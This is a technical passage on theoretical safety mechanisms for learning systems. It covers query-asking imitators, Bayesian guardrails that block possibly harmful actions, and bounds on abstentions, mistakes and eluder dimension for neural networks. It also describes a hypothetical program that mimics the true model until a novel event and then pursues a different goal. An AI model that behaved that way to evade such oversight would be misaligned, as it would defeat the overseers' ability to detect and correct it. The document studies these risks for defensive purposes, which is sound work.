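| Prior weight w | Total error of full Bayesian prediction, at most | 1/w | Theorem 1's bound on the sum of cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 2.3 | 10 | 5 × 10¹¹ |
| 1/1,000 | 6.9 | 1,000 | 5 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1/1,000,000 | 13.8 | 1 million | 5 × 10³¹ |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 69 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1 × 10¹²⁸ |

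The last row is not extreme. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the class could be all programs that compute a policy, with prior weights that halve for each extra bit of length. Under that prior, a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ corresponds to a program of about 100 bits, the size of about 13 characters of plain text.

### Where 1/w enters the proof

The proof of Theorem 1 tracks the n most probable models, which the learner reselects after every observation. The factor 1/w arises because this group changes. For any history h, let ρ(h) be the sum, over the n most probable models after h, of each model's prior weight times the probability it gave to h.

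As a result, ρ is not a proper probability. Suppose n = 1 and there are two models with weight 1/2 each, one certain that the next symbol is 0 and the other certain that it is 1. Before the observation, ρ is 1/2. The first model leads if the symbol is 0 and the second leads if it is 1, and ρ is still 1/2 in either case. The values for the two possible futures therefore add up to 1, which exceeds the starting value by 1/2.

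The paper's Lemma 7 limits this excess. In each round, it divides the excess by ρ(h) and averages over histories, weighting each by its true probability μ(h), so each history's excess is multiplied by μ(h)/ρ(h). The n best models have at least as much combined weight as the truth would contribute alone, so ρ(h) is at least w × μ(h), and the ratio is at most 1/w. Before this multiplication, the excesses add up to at most 1 over the whole run, because ρ never exceeds the full Bayesian average, whose probabilities add up to 1. The expected total is therefore at most 1/w.

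Full Bayesian prediction always averages over the same models, so there is no excess to bound. The ratio of the true probability to the learner's probability appears only inside a logarithm, so the bound is ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the truth.

The rest of the proof adds three factors of 1/α. The average prediction of the top n models has a total squared error of at most 6/w + 3. But the imitator uses the lowest prediction of any single model, and a model in the top set may make up as little as a fraction α of the average. Bounding that model's error using the error of the average multiplies the bound by 1/α². The top set can contain up to 1/α models, so adding up their errors multiplies it by another 1/α.

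The cube arises because the imitator learns only from queries. The proof bounds the squared disagreement between models in rounds where the demonstrator acts, and those rounds occur with probability θ. Multiplying θ² by θ gives θ³.

Cohen and colleagues call their route to the bound "fairly circuitous" and don't know whether a better rate is possible. Christiano's example shows that the worst case requires about 1/w queries, so an improved theorem might lower the exponent from four to something closer to one. It couldn't reduce the dependence to log(1/w) without further assumptions about the models.

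### The theorem and the travel agency

Cohen and colleagues ran the travel-agency example for 32,768 rounds with α = 10⁻¹⁴. There are 17 actions, since the demonstrator can send any of 16 combinations of answers or do nothing when no client has made a request. With a uniform prior, w is 1/531,441, and Theorem 1 gives

17 × 10⁴² × (24 × 531,441 + 12) ≈ 2.2 × 10⁵⁰.

This bound allows about 6 × 10¹⁹ queries over 32,768 rounds. Over 20 random seeds, the imitator made an average of about 487 queries, or 1.5% of rounds. Clients make requests in three-eighths of rounds on average, so it queried for about 4% of requests. No client quit, although a client would have quit as soon as the recommendations fitted some other set of preferences more than 100 times better than their own.

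Part of the gap comes from the choice of α. With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the chance of ever losing the true model is at most about five in a billion. If the designers accepted a 1% chance, they could raise α to about 2 × 10⁻⁸, but the bound would still be about 3 × 10³¹.

The analysis is also loose even without uncertainty about the demonstrator. If the class contains only the true model, then w = 1 and the imitator would never query. Yet with α = 0.01 and 17 possible actions, the formula gives a bound of about 600 million queries.

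The rest of the gap comes from the structure of the class. With 531,441 equally weighted hypotheses arranged as in Christiano's example, a learner that must never be wrong could need 531,440 queries, more than the number of rounds in the run. Even the tightest possible worst-case bound that depended only on w would therefore be vacuous here. The restaurant models are much easier to tell apart, because each answer from the demonstrator gives evidence about four of the 12 unknown values.

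A rough calculation comes close to the observed figure. Suppose a client's true probability of "yes" to some question is 1/3, and the rival value is 2/3. Each "no" doubles the odds in favour of the truth and each "yes" halves them. Since "no" is twice as common, the odds double on average about once every three answers. They must reach 10¹⁴, or about 2⁴⁶·⁵, before the rival leaves the top set, which takes about 140 answers. Three clients would need about 420, and somewhat more because the imitator has to wait for the slowest of each client's four questions. In this class, the number of queries grows with log(1/α), while the theorem's bound grows with 1/α³.

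In the paper's snapshot of one run after 1,000 rounds, the true model gives one combination of answers for the second client a probability of 0.22. A model that is wrong about a single question gives it 0.11. This rival's posterior weight is about one four-millionth of the truth's, but it is still far above α, so the imitator uses the lower probability, 0.11. Applying the same rule to all 16 combinations leaves a query probability of about 63% for that client, even though nearly all the posterior weight is on the true model.

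The paper's main safety result, Theorem 5, has the same large constant. It bounds the probability that the imitator causes a bad event that the demonstrator would be very unlikely to cause. In this example, the bound is below 1 only for events that the demonstrator would cause with probability less than about e^(−6 × 10¹⁹). The imitator's good behaviour in the runs comes from Theorem 2 and the rule of taking the lowest probability, neither of which depends on that constant.

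The experiment shows that a vacuous bound doesn't imply frequent queries. But the experiment made its 487 queries with a model class in which every wrong model keeps making slightly wrong predictions that the data can show to be wrong. The result gives no reason to expect so few queries when a wrong model can make the same predictions as the true one for a long time.

### Can initial training raise w?

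Cohen and colleagues argue informally that initial training can reduce the problem. The demonstrator makes the first N decisions while the imitator observes, and the resulting posterior serves as the prior in the theorem. If half of the models confidently predict the wrong action in some round, the truth's weight nearly doubles, so the bound falls by a factor of up to 16. Starting from a weight of 1/1,000, ten such rounds make the truth the leading model by a wide margin. But if only one model is ruled out per round, as in the lock example, ten rounds raise the weight only to 1/990.

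In the Forum discussion with Christiano, Cohen called the one-at-a-time pattern "pretty preposterous" for the real world. He argued that if the first observation is a paragraph of text, at least half of the models that start with more weight than the truth will predict something else. Christiano accepted that the practical bound would be logarithmic for a while, but replied that the guarantee would then rest mostly on this step, which the theorem doesn't cover. Cohen agreed that the step might be hard to formalize without adding it as an assumption.

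Christiano also objects that training might never expose a competent surviving model, because such a model errs very rarely, perhaps less than once in any feasible training period. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) supports this concern with a construction in which the learner's hypotheses are programs and shorter programs get more prior weight. For any program in the class, there is another that behaves identically until some new event occurs and then pursues a different goal. The second program needs only the extra code that describes the event and the new behaviour. If that code takes 20 bits, the second program's prior weight is at least about a millionth of the first's.

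Training can't change that ratio until the event happens, because both programs have made the same predictions. With α = 10⁻¹⁴ and nearly all of the weight on the truth, a rival that needs up to 46 extra bits would stay in the top set however much data the imitator had seen. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so simple new events don't run out at any useful rate. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

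The designer often wants a query in such a situation. The same 2024 paper recommends the imitator as a safer reference for constraining an agent that maximizes reward, because it asks for help where an ordinary Bayesian imitator would give some probability to the rival's behaviour. The paper doesn't test this proposal, because the exact algorithm takes too much computation to run. With this construction, initial training can eliminate clumsy models quickly without ending queries. How much trouble the remaining rivals cause depends on their prior weight relative to the truth's, a ratio discussed in a later section.

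Training doesn't make Theorem 1 useful for short runs either. If training raised w to 1/2 in the travel-agency example, and the designers accepted a 1% chance of losing the truth, the theorem would still only limit the queries to about 8 billion. That limit is lower than the number of rounds only in runs of more than about 8 billion rounds.

### Prior weight in bounds on harm

A system can use the same set of plausible models to block actions without asking anyone. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that rejects an action if its probability of harm might be too high. The paper compares the guardrail to a committee whose members have different theories of the world, one of which is correct. A majority vote can overlook a danger that only the correct member sees. Following the most worried member is safe, but some members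 may have very implausible theories, so the guardrail needs a rule for which theories are plausible enough to count.

Their first result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior weight w. It follows that the true probability of harm is at most

the largest value, over all theories, of (posterior weight × predicted probability of harm) / (δw).

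With w = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 0.01, the formula divides by 10⁻⁸. A theory with a posterior weight of 10⁻⁷ that predicts harm with probability 1 would then give a bound of 10. This bound is vacuous because no probability exceeds 1, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen.

A stronger version uses the imitator's top set. If α is less than δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest probability predicted by any theory in the set. This bound can't exceed 1, but a small w requires a small α, which lets very unlikely theories into the set. In the example, α has to be below 10⁻⁸, so a theory with a posterior weight of one in a hundred million can block an action.

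An example with two theories shows that the guarantee on the truth's posterior weight is tight. Suppose the true theory has a small prior weight w and assigns probability δ to a particular first observation, while its rival assigns that observation probability 1. The theories agree about everything afterwards. With probability δ, the observation occurs and the truth's weight falls to about δw. Later data can't restore it, because both theories predict that data equally well.

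The dependence on w disappears if the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and the theories all make different predictions. The posterior then converges to the truth, and after enough data the guardrail can rely on the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted harm. But the theorem gives no upper bound on how much data this takes, and Bengio and colleagues consider the assumption unrealistic.

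One experiment tested the guardrails in a game with ten actions and 1,024 equally weighted candidate reward vectors. Any action whose reward exceeded a threshold caused an explosion, which ended the game. With α close to 0, the guardrails rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α close to 1, they rejected few actions and explosions were frequent.

In a separate test without a guardrail, the highest prediction in the top set exceeded the true probability of harm more often than the theorem guarantees, especially for larger α. The guaranteed frequency is 1 − α/w, which is negative, and therefore vacuous, once α exceeds about 0.001. However, the high overall success rate came from less dangerous actions, and for actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually led to underestimates.

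A guardrail that rejects too many actions corresponds to an imitator that queries too often. Bengio and colleagues do not bound how often their guardrail blocks harmless actions, and list this as an open problem. However much data there is, simple theories that fit it may still predict harm from a safe action. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour might help, but this would again raise the question of how often the system needs the mentor.

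Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, avoid the dependence on w by changing what they guarantee. They propose training a predictor to approximate the Bayesian posterior, with a guardrail that withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would add too much risk. Under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that would be dangerous behind this guardrail. The argument relies on dangerous predictors being rare among those that training could produce, and on training never rewarding a predictor for the consequences of its answers.

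This theorem measures danger by the Bayesian posterior, whereas the 2024 bounds concern the true theory. The prior weight of the truth therefore drops out of the formula, but it still matters. If the true theory starts with very little weight and the data don't reveal the danger, a harmful action may have a low posterior probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues explicitly say the guarantee doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes due to a lack of data. The theorem also doesn't limit how many answers the guardrail withholds.

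## Is the explosion real for networks, or only a weakness of the proofs?

A better proof could lower the previous sections' upper bounds on abstentions for networks, but not to a useful size if the learner must never be wrong. Even a single artificial neuron can require about 10^236 abstentions on small black-and-white images. If the learner may make mistakes, some tiny networks still have no finite bound on the number of mistakes, but the total size of the learner's errors on them can be finite.

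### A lower bound for one neuron

A threshold neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. If the inputs are n binary digits, then for any string of n digits, some choice of weights and threshold makes the neuron output 1 on that string alone. The weights are +1 where the string has a 1 and −1 where it has a 0, and the threshold is the number of 1s. Each digit that differs from the string lowers the sum by 1, so only an exact match reaches the threshold. For the string 101, the weights are +1, −1 and +1, and the threshold is 2. The input 101 gives a sum of 2, while 111, 100 and 001 each give 1.

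The neuron's hypothesis class therefore contains every function in the lock example, so it too can force 2ⁿ − 1 abstentions. It also contains the function that is always 0, given by a threshold of n + 1. After 2ⁿ − 1 negative answers, the last string could still be positive or negative, so the learner has to abstain once more. That makes one abstention for every possible input. A learner that memorizes answers never needs more than that, so the KWIK dimension of this class is exactly 2ⁿ.

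There are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10^236, possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels. A system that receives a billion such images a day could therefore have to query on every one for as long as it runs.

The explosion doesn't require an overparameterized network, one with far more weights than the task needs. This neuron has 784 weights and one threshold, and the argument uses only weights of +1 and −1. With such weights and whole-number thresholds, the class has fewer than 10^239 functions. The bound |H| − 1 is therefore less than a thousand times too high, a small gap for numbers this large. Majority vote would make at most 793 mistakes on the same class.

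Adding hypotheses to a class can't reduce the number of abstentions it requires, because the adversary can still use the same inputs and answers. So any network that can reproduce this neuron's functions also needs at least 2ⁿ abstentions.

The lower bound assumes worst-case inputs. Nearly all of the 10^236 possible images look like random static, and a camera would never produce most of them. The bound also assumes that the learner can't rule out a neuron that responds to a single pattern of static. A better algorithm can't help unless we restrict the inputs, rule out such neurons, or allow the learner to make mistakes.

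### Infinitely many mistakes with two hidden units

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. *Online Realizable Regression and Applications for ReLU Networks* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) proves that even networks with one input, two ReLUs in a single hidden layer, and all weights between −1 and 1 have infinite Littlestone dimension, so for any number m, an adversary can force a learner to make m mistakes. An earlier result in *Mistake-bounded online learning with operation caps* (Geneson, Li and Tang, 2025) needed four hidden units and did not limit the size of the weights.

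The proof uses functions of the form

f(x) = ReLU(θ − x) − ReLU(θ − x − ε).

Such a function equals ε when x is at most θ − ε, slopes down to 0 as x rises to θ, and stays at 0 from there. It is a threshold rule with a very low step at an unknown location.

The adversary chooses an input near the middle of the range where θ could still lie. It then gives whichever of the two answers, 0 or ε, the learner did not predict. Either answer leaves almost half of the range, so the adversary can do this again. The slope uses up a little of the range each time, but a step of ε = 2^−(m+2) is small enough to allow m mistakes. For three mistakes, ε is 1/32:

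| Round | Possible values of θ | Input | Prediction | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −31/32 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/32 |
| 2 | 1/32 to 1 | 1/2 | 1/32 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/32 to 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/32 |

After round 3, θ can still be anywhere from 9/32 to 1/2, so all three answers are consistent with a network in the class. The adversary's plan is a tree that branches on each answer. *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) defines the Littlestone dimension as the depth of the largest complete tree in which each branch has a hypothesis that fits it. This class has such trees of every depth. The number of abstentions is also unbounded if the learner must be exactly right, because the KWIK dimension is never smaller than the Littlestone dimension.

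This bound is infinite only if numbers have unlimited precision. The network has seven adjustable numbers, so if a computer stores each in 16 bits, majority vote makes at most 112 mistakes. If the input also has 16 bits, a learner that memorizes answers abstains at most 65,536 times. Rounding doesn't help with the single neuron, because its inputs are already binary and its weights +1 or −1. Its bound stays at 10^236, which in practice is worse than the infinite bound because rounding reduces only the latter.

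### Mistake bounds with a margin

The adversary can keep halving the range because it can place inputs arbitrarily close to the boundary between two answers. Learning theorists often prevent this by assuming a margin, a minimum distance between every input and the boundary. In *Online Learning of Neural Networks*, Daniely, Mehalel and Mossel (2025) study the effect of a margin for networks whose neurons each output +1 or −1.

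Each neuron in the first hidden layer divides the input space in two with a flat boundary. Daniely and colleagues prove that if every input has length at most 1 and lies at least γ from each of these boundaries, the best mistake bound depends mainly on the totally separable packing number TS(d, γ), where d is the input dimension. This is the largest number of points that fit in a ball of radius 1 so that each pair can be separated by a flat boundary that stays at least γ from all the points.

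The learner makes at most about TS(d, γ)/γ² mistakes, ignoring logarithmic factors. The cuts divide the ball into regions, and the network gives the same output throughout a region. At most TS(d, γ) regions can contain inputs, because one input from each region would form a packing of this kind. The proof also shows that at most TS(d, γ) of the first-layer neurons matter. The learner makes at most 1/γ² mistakes in finding each neuron's cut, and at most one more in finding the output for each region.

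The packing number can be enormous. If black pixels have the value −1/28 and white pixels +1/28, every 784-pixel image has length 1. Any two images differ in some pixel, and a cut at zero on that pixel separates them. All 2⁷⁸⁴ images lie exactly 1/28 from this cut, so TS(784, 1/28) is at least 10^236. More generally, Daniely and colleagues show that for γ up to 1/2,

max{(2⌊1/(2γ√d)⌋)^d, d} ≤ TS(d, γ) ≤ (1.5/γ)^d,

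where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Even with a margin of 1/2, the packing number is therefore at least d.

They also prove that any learner can be forced to make about TS(d, γ) mistakes on some networks. For the images, such a network has one first-layer neuron per pixel and one second-layer neuron for each image it labels positive. With enough second-layer neurons, networks of this kind can produce any labelling of the images, so the answers for earlier images give no information about the next one, and the adversary can contradict the learner on all 10^236 images.

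But the second layer might need almost 10^236 neurons to do this. Majority vote makes at most 16 billion mistakes when learning a network with a billion 16-bit weights, whatever the network's margin. The exponential lower bound holds for a learner that knows the first-layer margin but has no limit on the network's width. It doesn't show that learning networks of realistic size requires that many mistakes.

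### Two assumptions that reduce the number of mistakes

Daniely and colleagues prove much smaller bounds under either of two further assumptions. One is that the output depends on only k hidden directions, each a fixed weighted sum of the inputs. For example, an image classifier might depend on only three weighted sums of its 784 pixels. The learner isn't given the directions in advance, but its mistake bound still falls to about TS(k, γ)/γ², which doesn't depend on the number of pixels.

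With three directions and a margin of 0.1, this is at most 15³ × 100, or 337,500. The logarithm and the constant in the proof raise that to about 100 million. With ten directions, the first figure becomes about 6 × 10¹³, before including the logarithm and the constant.

The number of relevant directions replaces the number of inputs because every neuron that matters separates two regions with different outputs. If such a neuron's boundary depended on an irrelevant direction, moving an input in that direction could take it across the boundary and change the output, so the direction would be relevant after all.

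The other assumption is that every neuron in the network has a margin of at least γ, including the neurons in later layers and the output neurons. The mistake bound is then about

log|Y| / γ^(4L+2),

where |Y| is the number of possible outputs and L is the number of hidden layers. It depends on neither the number of inputs nor the width of the network. For yes-or-no outputs and a margin of 0.1, it is about a million mistakes with one hidden layer, 10¹⁰ with two and 10⁴² with ten, before logarithmic factors. Daniely and colleagues leave open whether the exponential growth with depth is necessary.

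The proof treats each neuron's output as the result of a weighted vote by the layer below. If the vote is never close, meaning its margin is always at least γ, a small sample of voters gives the same result, just as a small poll can predict a landslide. About 1/γ⁴ neurons are enough to reproduce one neuron in the layer above, so L layers require about 1/γ^(4L) first-layer neurons. Learning each of them can take up to 1/γ² mistakes. The giant image network doesn't satisfy the margin assumption, because its output neuron's margin can be as small as one divided by the number of second-layer neurons.

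The algorithms behind these bounds also must be given the margin in advance. Daniely and colleagues give a version that works without it, but a bound of M mistakes grows to the order of M⁴, so a million becomes 10²⁴. The computation is impractical too, because even in the most favourable cases, a margin of 0.1 requires the learner to maintain more than ten billion competing predictors.

Neither assumption solves the abstention problem, as a single neuron again shows. Suppose the learner knows that every image lies at least 0.1 from the neuron's boundary. The perceptron algorithm, which adjusts the weights after each error, then makes at most a few hundred mistakes. But there is a set of more than 10^125 images in which any two differ in at least 79 pixels. One can build such a set by repeatedly choosing an image and discarding all those that differ from it in fewer than 79 pixels. Each choice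 removes fewer than 10^111 of the 10^236 possible images.

For every image in this collection, some neuron with a margin of 0.1 outputs 1 on that image and 0 on all the others. The adversary can therefore repeat the lock example with these images and force more than 10^125 abstentions. Each of these neurons has only one direction and no later layers, so it satisfies both assumptions that made the mistake bounds small.

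### Why the total squared error can be finite

So far, every wrong answer has counted as one mistake, however small the error. In regression, where the output is a number, it is natural to measure the size of the error instead. Doron-Arad and colleagues show that this change can make an infinite bound finite for the same kind of network.

In the two-ReLU example, the adversary needs a step of 2⁻²², about 0.00000024, to force 20 mistakes. Even if the learner picks the wrong one of the two answers every time, its squared errors add up to about 10⁻¹². The adversary can force more mistakes only by making the step smaller, and the squared error of each mistake shrinks much faster than the number of mistakes grows.

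Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2010) give an even simpler contrast in *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities*. Functions that jump from 1 to 0 at an unknown point have infinite Littlestone dimension. If each function instead slopes down from 1 to 0 at a fixed, finite rate, a learner can make its average absolute error approach that of the best function in the class. A small uncertainty about where the slope begins then causes only a small prediction error.

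To extend this reasoning to larger networks, Doron-Arad and colleagues use lists of representative functions. At a given resolution r, every function in the class must be within r of some representative on every input. If two possible answers in some round differ by much more than r, no representative can be close to both a function that gives one answer and a function that gives the other. The representatives compatible with each answer therefore form two separate groups, at least one of which contains no more than half the list. A suitable learner can use this to make large errors rule out many representatives, much as majority vote does with hypotheses.

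A class of networks with p weights typically needs a list of about (A/r)^p representatives, where A is a constant that depends on the network. Such a list can halve only about p log₂(A/r) times. As r shrinks, the number of possible errors of that size grows logarithmically, while the loss from each shrinks in proportion to r, so the total loss is finite and roughly proportional to p. If even the smallest difference counts as a full mistake, r is effectively zero, so every function needs its own representative and the list is infinite.

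Numerical outputs alone do not guarantee a finite total squared error. Doron-Arad and colleagues also prove that this total has no finite bound for the class of all functions with limited slope on two or more inputs. The networks have a finite bound because a finite number of weights describes each function.

The simplest case is a single ReLU with no threshold, whose input and weight vectors have length at most 1. A learner can start with all weights at zero and, after each round, correct them by the error times the input. Each correction reduces the squared distance to the true weights by at least the squared error in that round. The squared distance starts at no more than 1, so the total squared error over an infinite run is at most 1. The prediction can therefore be wrong by 0.1 or more in at most 100 rounds, however many inputs the ReLU has.

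### A numerical case for width and depth

For a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of k ReLUs, Doron-Arad and colleagues prove that a learner can keep its total squared error to at most order k² log⁴ d. They limit the input vector and each ReLU's weight vector to length 1, and the output to between −1 and 1. When d is much larger than k², an adversary can force a total squared error of order k² log(d/k²), so no learner can avoid the k² factor in that case.

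For a network with 10 ReLUs and 784 inputs, k² is 100 and log⁴ d is about 2,000, so the upper bound is about 200,000 times an unspecified constant. The explicit adversary in the paper forces a total of at least 25, so the best achievable total may be thousands of times smaller than the upper bound.

Even the larger figure could be useful in a long run. A learner that always predicts 0 has a squared error of at most 1 per round, so a bound of 200,000 on the total squared error is a better guarantee once the run has more than 200,000 rounds. Over a billion rounds, it limits the average squared error to 0.0002, though it still allows errors of 0.1 or more in up to 20 million rounds.

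For deeper networks, the total is of order k^L apart from logarithmic factors, where k is now the width of each hidden layer. Here L counts the output layer as well, so one hidden layer means L = 2. Doron-Arad and colleagues show that growth of this order is unavoidable when d is much larger than k^L. With fewer inputs, another of their bounds is often much better. It is of order

(kd + Lk²) × L × log(kd),

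where the expression in brackets is roughly the number of weights. The table compares the two for 784 inputs, without constant factors. The k^L column also omits logarithmic factors, which can be very large for deep networks.

| Width k | Hidden layers | k^L | Bound based on the number of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 100 | 140,000 |
| 10 | 3 | 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 million | 76 million |
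| 1,000 | 3 | 10¹² | 260 million |
| 3,000 | 99 | about 10^348 | 1.3 trillion |

The last network has about 900 million weights. If the missing constant were 1, its average squared error over ten trillion rounds would be at most 0.13. This guarantee is weak but not vacuous, whereas the abstention bound for a network of this size has billions of digits.

These results require the true function to be in the class, and most don't come with a practical algorithm. The simple correction rule works only for one ReLU. For two or more, Doron-Arad and colleagues show, using a standard conjecture about computational hardness, that a fast learner probably can't keep its total error much below d if each of its predictions must come from a network of the same kind. They leave open whether a fast learner could do better with predictions from outside the class.

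The finite totals also don't apply directly to yes-or-no decisions. If a system calls a load safe whenever a network's output is above 0.5, outputs of 0.4999 and 0.5001 are almost equal but lead to opposite verdicts. A margin again limits the mistakes. If the true output always stays at least 0.1 from the cut-off, every wrong verdict has a squared error of at least 0.01, so a total squared error of 200,000 allows at most 20 million wrong verdicts. For a single ReLU, the limit is 100. But the learner sees its error only after it has predicted, so it can't use a small total to decide when to query.

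## If a network predicts well, why can it still need many queries?

A learner can predict well with one function that is accurate on the inputs it receives, but it can't know that a query is unnecessary unless all the functions that still fit the data give the same output on the next input. For a single ReLU, the correction rule in the previous section meets the first requirement by keeping the total squared error small over any number of rounds. But when each input has 784 coordinates, the second requirement can fail more than 10^392 times in a row.

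Dong, Yang and Ma (2021) draw the same contrast in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*. An online learner has to be right only about the points it meets, while a learner that relies on confidence bounds needs every model that fits the past data to extrapolate accurately to all future data.

### The eluder dimension and the star number

Russo and Van Roy introduced the eluder dimension in 2013 to measure how long such disagreement can last. According to *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* (2025), they compared the dimension to the number of questions a politician can answer without revealing a position.

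Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, use the following definition. Fix a true function f* and a tolerance ε. A list of inputs x₁, ..., xₘ is an eluder sequence if, for each xᵢ, the class contains a function fᵢ with

|fᵢ(xᵢ) − f*(xᵢ)| > ε and (fᵢ(x₁) − f*(x₁))² + ... + (fᵢ(xᵢ₋₁) − f*(xᵢ₋₁))² ≤ ε².

So fᵢ fits all the earlier answers almost perfectly and still differs from the truth at xᵢ. The eluder dimension at ε is the length of the longest such sequence over all f* in the class and all tolerances of at least ε. The star number has the same definition, except that fᵢ must stay close to f* on all the other inputs in the list, both earlier and later. This condition is stricter, so the star number is never larger than the eluder dimension.

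When the answers are yes or no, without noise, the eluder dimension equals the KWIK dimension. A learner that must never err abstains whenever two surviving hypotheses disagree. One of the two must differ from the truth on that input, so the inputs on which the learner abstains form an eluder sequence. Conversely, an adversary that presents the longest eluder sequence forces the learner to abstain on every input in it.

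The crane's four threshold rules disagree about loads of 2, 3 and 4 tonnes. Suppose all three loads are safe and arrive in that order. Rule 1 makes its first mistake on the 2-tonne load, rule 2 on the 3-tonne load, and rule 3 on the 4-tonne load. The eluder dimension is therefore 3, and for thresholds on n points it is n.

The star number is only 2. If rule 3 is true, the loads of 3 and 4 tonnes form a star, because rule 2 is wrong only about the 3-tonne load and rule 4 is wrong only about the 4-tonne load. No star can have three loads, because two of them would be on the same side of the true limit, and any rule that is wrong about the one farther from the limit is also wrong about the nearer one.

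The difference matters when the learner can choose its questions. With 1,000 possible limits, an adversary that picks the order of the loads can force 999 abstentions. A learner that sees all the loads in advance can use binary search and query only ten of them. In the lock example, choosing the questions doesn't help much, because each "negative" still rules out only one string. The star number in that example is 2ⁿ − 1, the same as the eluder dimension.

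For yes-or-no classes, Li, Foster and colleagues prove that a long eluder sequence always contains a fairly long star or threshold pattern. They colour each pair of inputs in the sequence red if the function that belongs to the earlier input is right about the later one, and blue if it is wrong. A group of inputs whose pairs are all red forms a star, and a group whose pairs are all blue behaves like thresholds. Ramsey's theorem guarantees a single-coloured group in any large enough collection. For example, any six inputs include three whose pairs are all the same colour. If neither pattern is longer than k, the eluder dimension is at most 4^k. They also show that some classes come close to this exponential gap.

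### Exponentially many caps on a sphere

Linear functions have a modest eluder dimension. If the input vectors have d coordinates and length at most 1, and the weight vectors have length at most R, it is of order d log(R/ε), and this bound cannot be improved. The dimension is modest because, as in the route-planning problem, the answers to queries in about d different directions nearly determine the function everywhere.

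A ReLU can be exactly zero over almost all of its inputs, so an answer of zero reveals very little. Take a point u on the unit sphere and the function

f(x) = ReLU(u·x − (1 − ε)),

where u·x is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. It is positive only on a small cap around u, where it rises to a height of ε. With ten inputs and ε = 0.05, the cap covers about four millionths of the sphere.

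Li, Foster and colleagues choose as many points as possible so that no point lies in another's cap. The caps may overlap at their edges, but each function is zero at every centre except its own, so the centres form a star if the true function is zero everywhere. When the ReLU's weights and threshold together have length at most R, there are at least (R/4ε)^(d/2) points. The table uses R = 2 and ε = 0.05, and omits the constant factor for linear functions.

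| Inputs (d) | Eluder dimension, linear functions | Eluder dimension, one ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 37 | at least 100,000 |
| 100 | about 370 | at least 10⁵⁰ |
| 784 | about 2,900 | at least 10^392 |

Dong and colleagues proved a similar result at the same time. Their lower bound grows like ε^−(d−1), which is also exponential in the number of inputs.

A learner that predicts zero at every centre is always right if the true function is zero, and is off by 0.05 at a single centre if the true function is one of the caps. For any ReLU in this class, the correction rule keeps the total squared error to at most 8. But a learner whose error must stay slightly below 0.05 has to query at every centre, because the function might rise at the next one.

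The hidden error can be large. Multiplying a ReLU's weights by ten makes its cap ten times as high without moving it, so with R = 20 the same 10^392 caps hide errors of 0.5.

The explosion comes from the ReLU's flat region, not from nonlinearity alone. A parity function multiplies together some subset of d inputs, each +1 or −1. There are 2^d such functions and they are far from linear, but their eluder dimension is at most d because each answer acts as a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2. If an activation function's slope always lies between μ and L, with μ above zero, the eluder dimension is at most of order d(L/μ)² log(RL/ε). For a ReLU, μ is zero, so this bound is infinite. The bound is also very large for a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens towards both ends. If its input ranges from −10 to 10, (L/μ)² is about 30 million.

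A learner can need exponentially many queries even when the true function is simple. Dong and colleagues consider a learner that searches a sphere for the point with the highest reward. The true reward is linear, but the learner's class contains all two-layer networks of width d. A standard method, called optimism, considers every network that fits the data so far and tries the point where any of them predicts the highest reward. Some network that fits the data always has a high, narrow bump at an untested point, so the method tests possible bumps one after another and needs exponentially many trials. Dong and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by requiring only accurate predictions along its path, but it guarantees only a local maximum of the reward.

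### When SAGE queries

Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, give an algorithm, SAGE, that separates the two requirements. It learns from a noisy expert who answers only when asked, and an adversary may choose the inputs. In the simplest case, an unknown function f* gives each input a score between −1 and 1, and the expert answers "unsafe" with probability (1 + f*(x))/2. The margin is the absolute value of the score. A score of 0.6 means the expert answers "unsafe" 80% of the time, and a score near zero means the answer is close to a coin toss.

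In each round t, SAGE does the following:

1. It uses an ordinary regression method to estimate the score, fₜ(xₜ), and predicts "unsafe" if the estimate is positive.
2. It considers every function in the class that has stayed close to its past estimates on the inputs it queried. The squared differences may add up to at most a limit Ψ, which is about four times the regression regret plus a logarithmic term.
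3. It finds the largest difference Δₜ between its current estimate and any of these functions at xₜ.
4. It queries if |fₜ(xₜ)| ≤ Δₜ, which means that one of these functions might reverse the prediction.

If the estimate is 0.6 and Δₜ is 0.3, every plausible score is at least 0.3, so SAGE doesn't make a query. If Δₜ is 0.7, the score could be negative, so SAGE makes one.

The regression regret, Reg, is the method's extra squared loss over T rounds compared with the best function in the class. For a finite class it is of order log|H|, and for linear functions it is of order d log T. Let T_ε be the number of rounds in which the true margin is ε or less, and let E be the eluder dimension at scale ε/4. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the two guarantees hold for every ε:

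extra errors ≤ εT_ε + Reg/ε

queries ≤ T_ε + Reg × E/ε²

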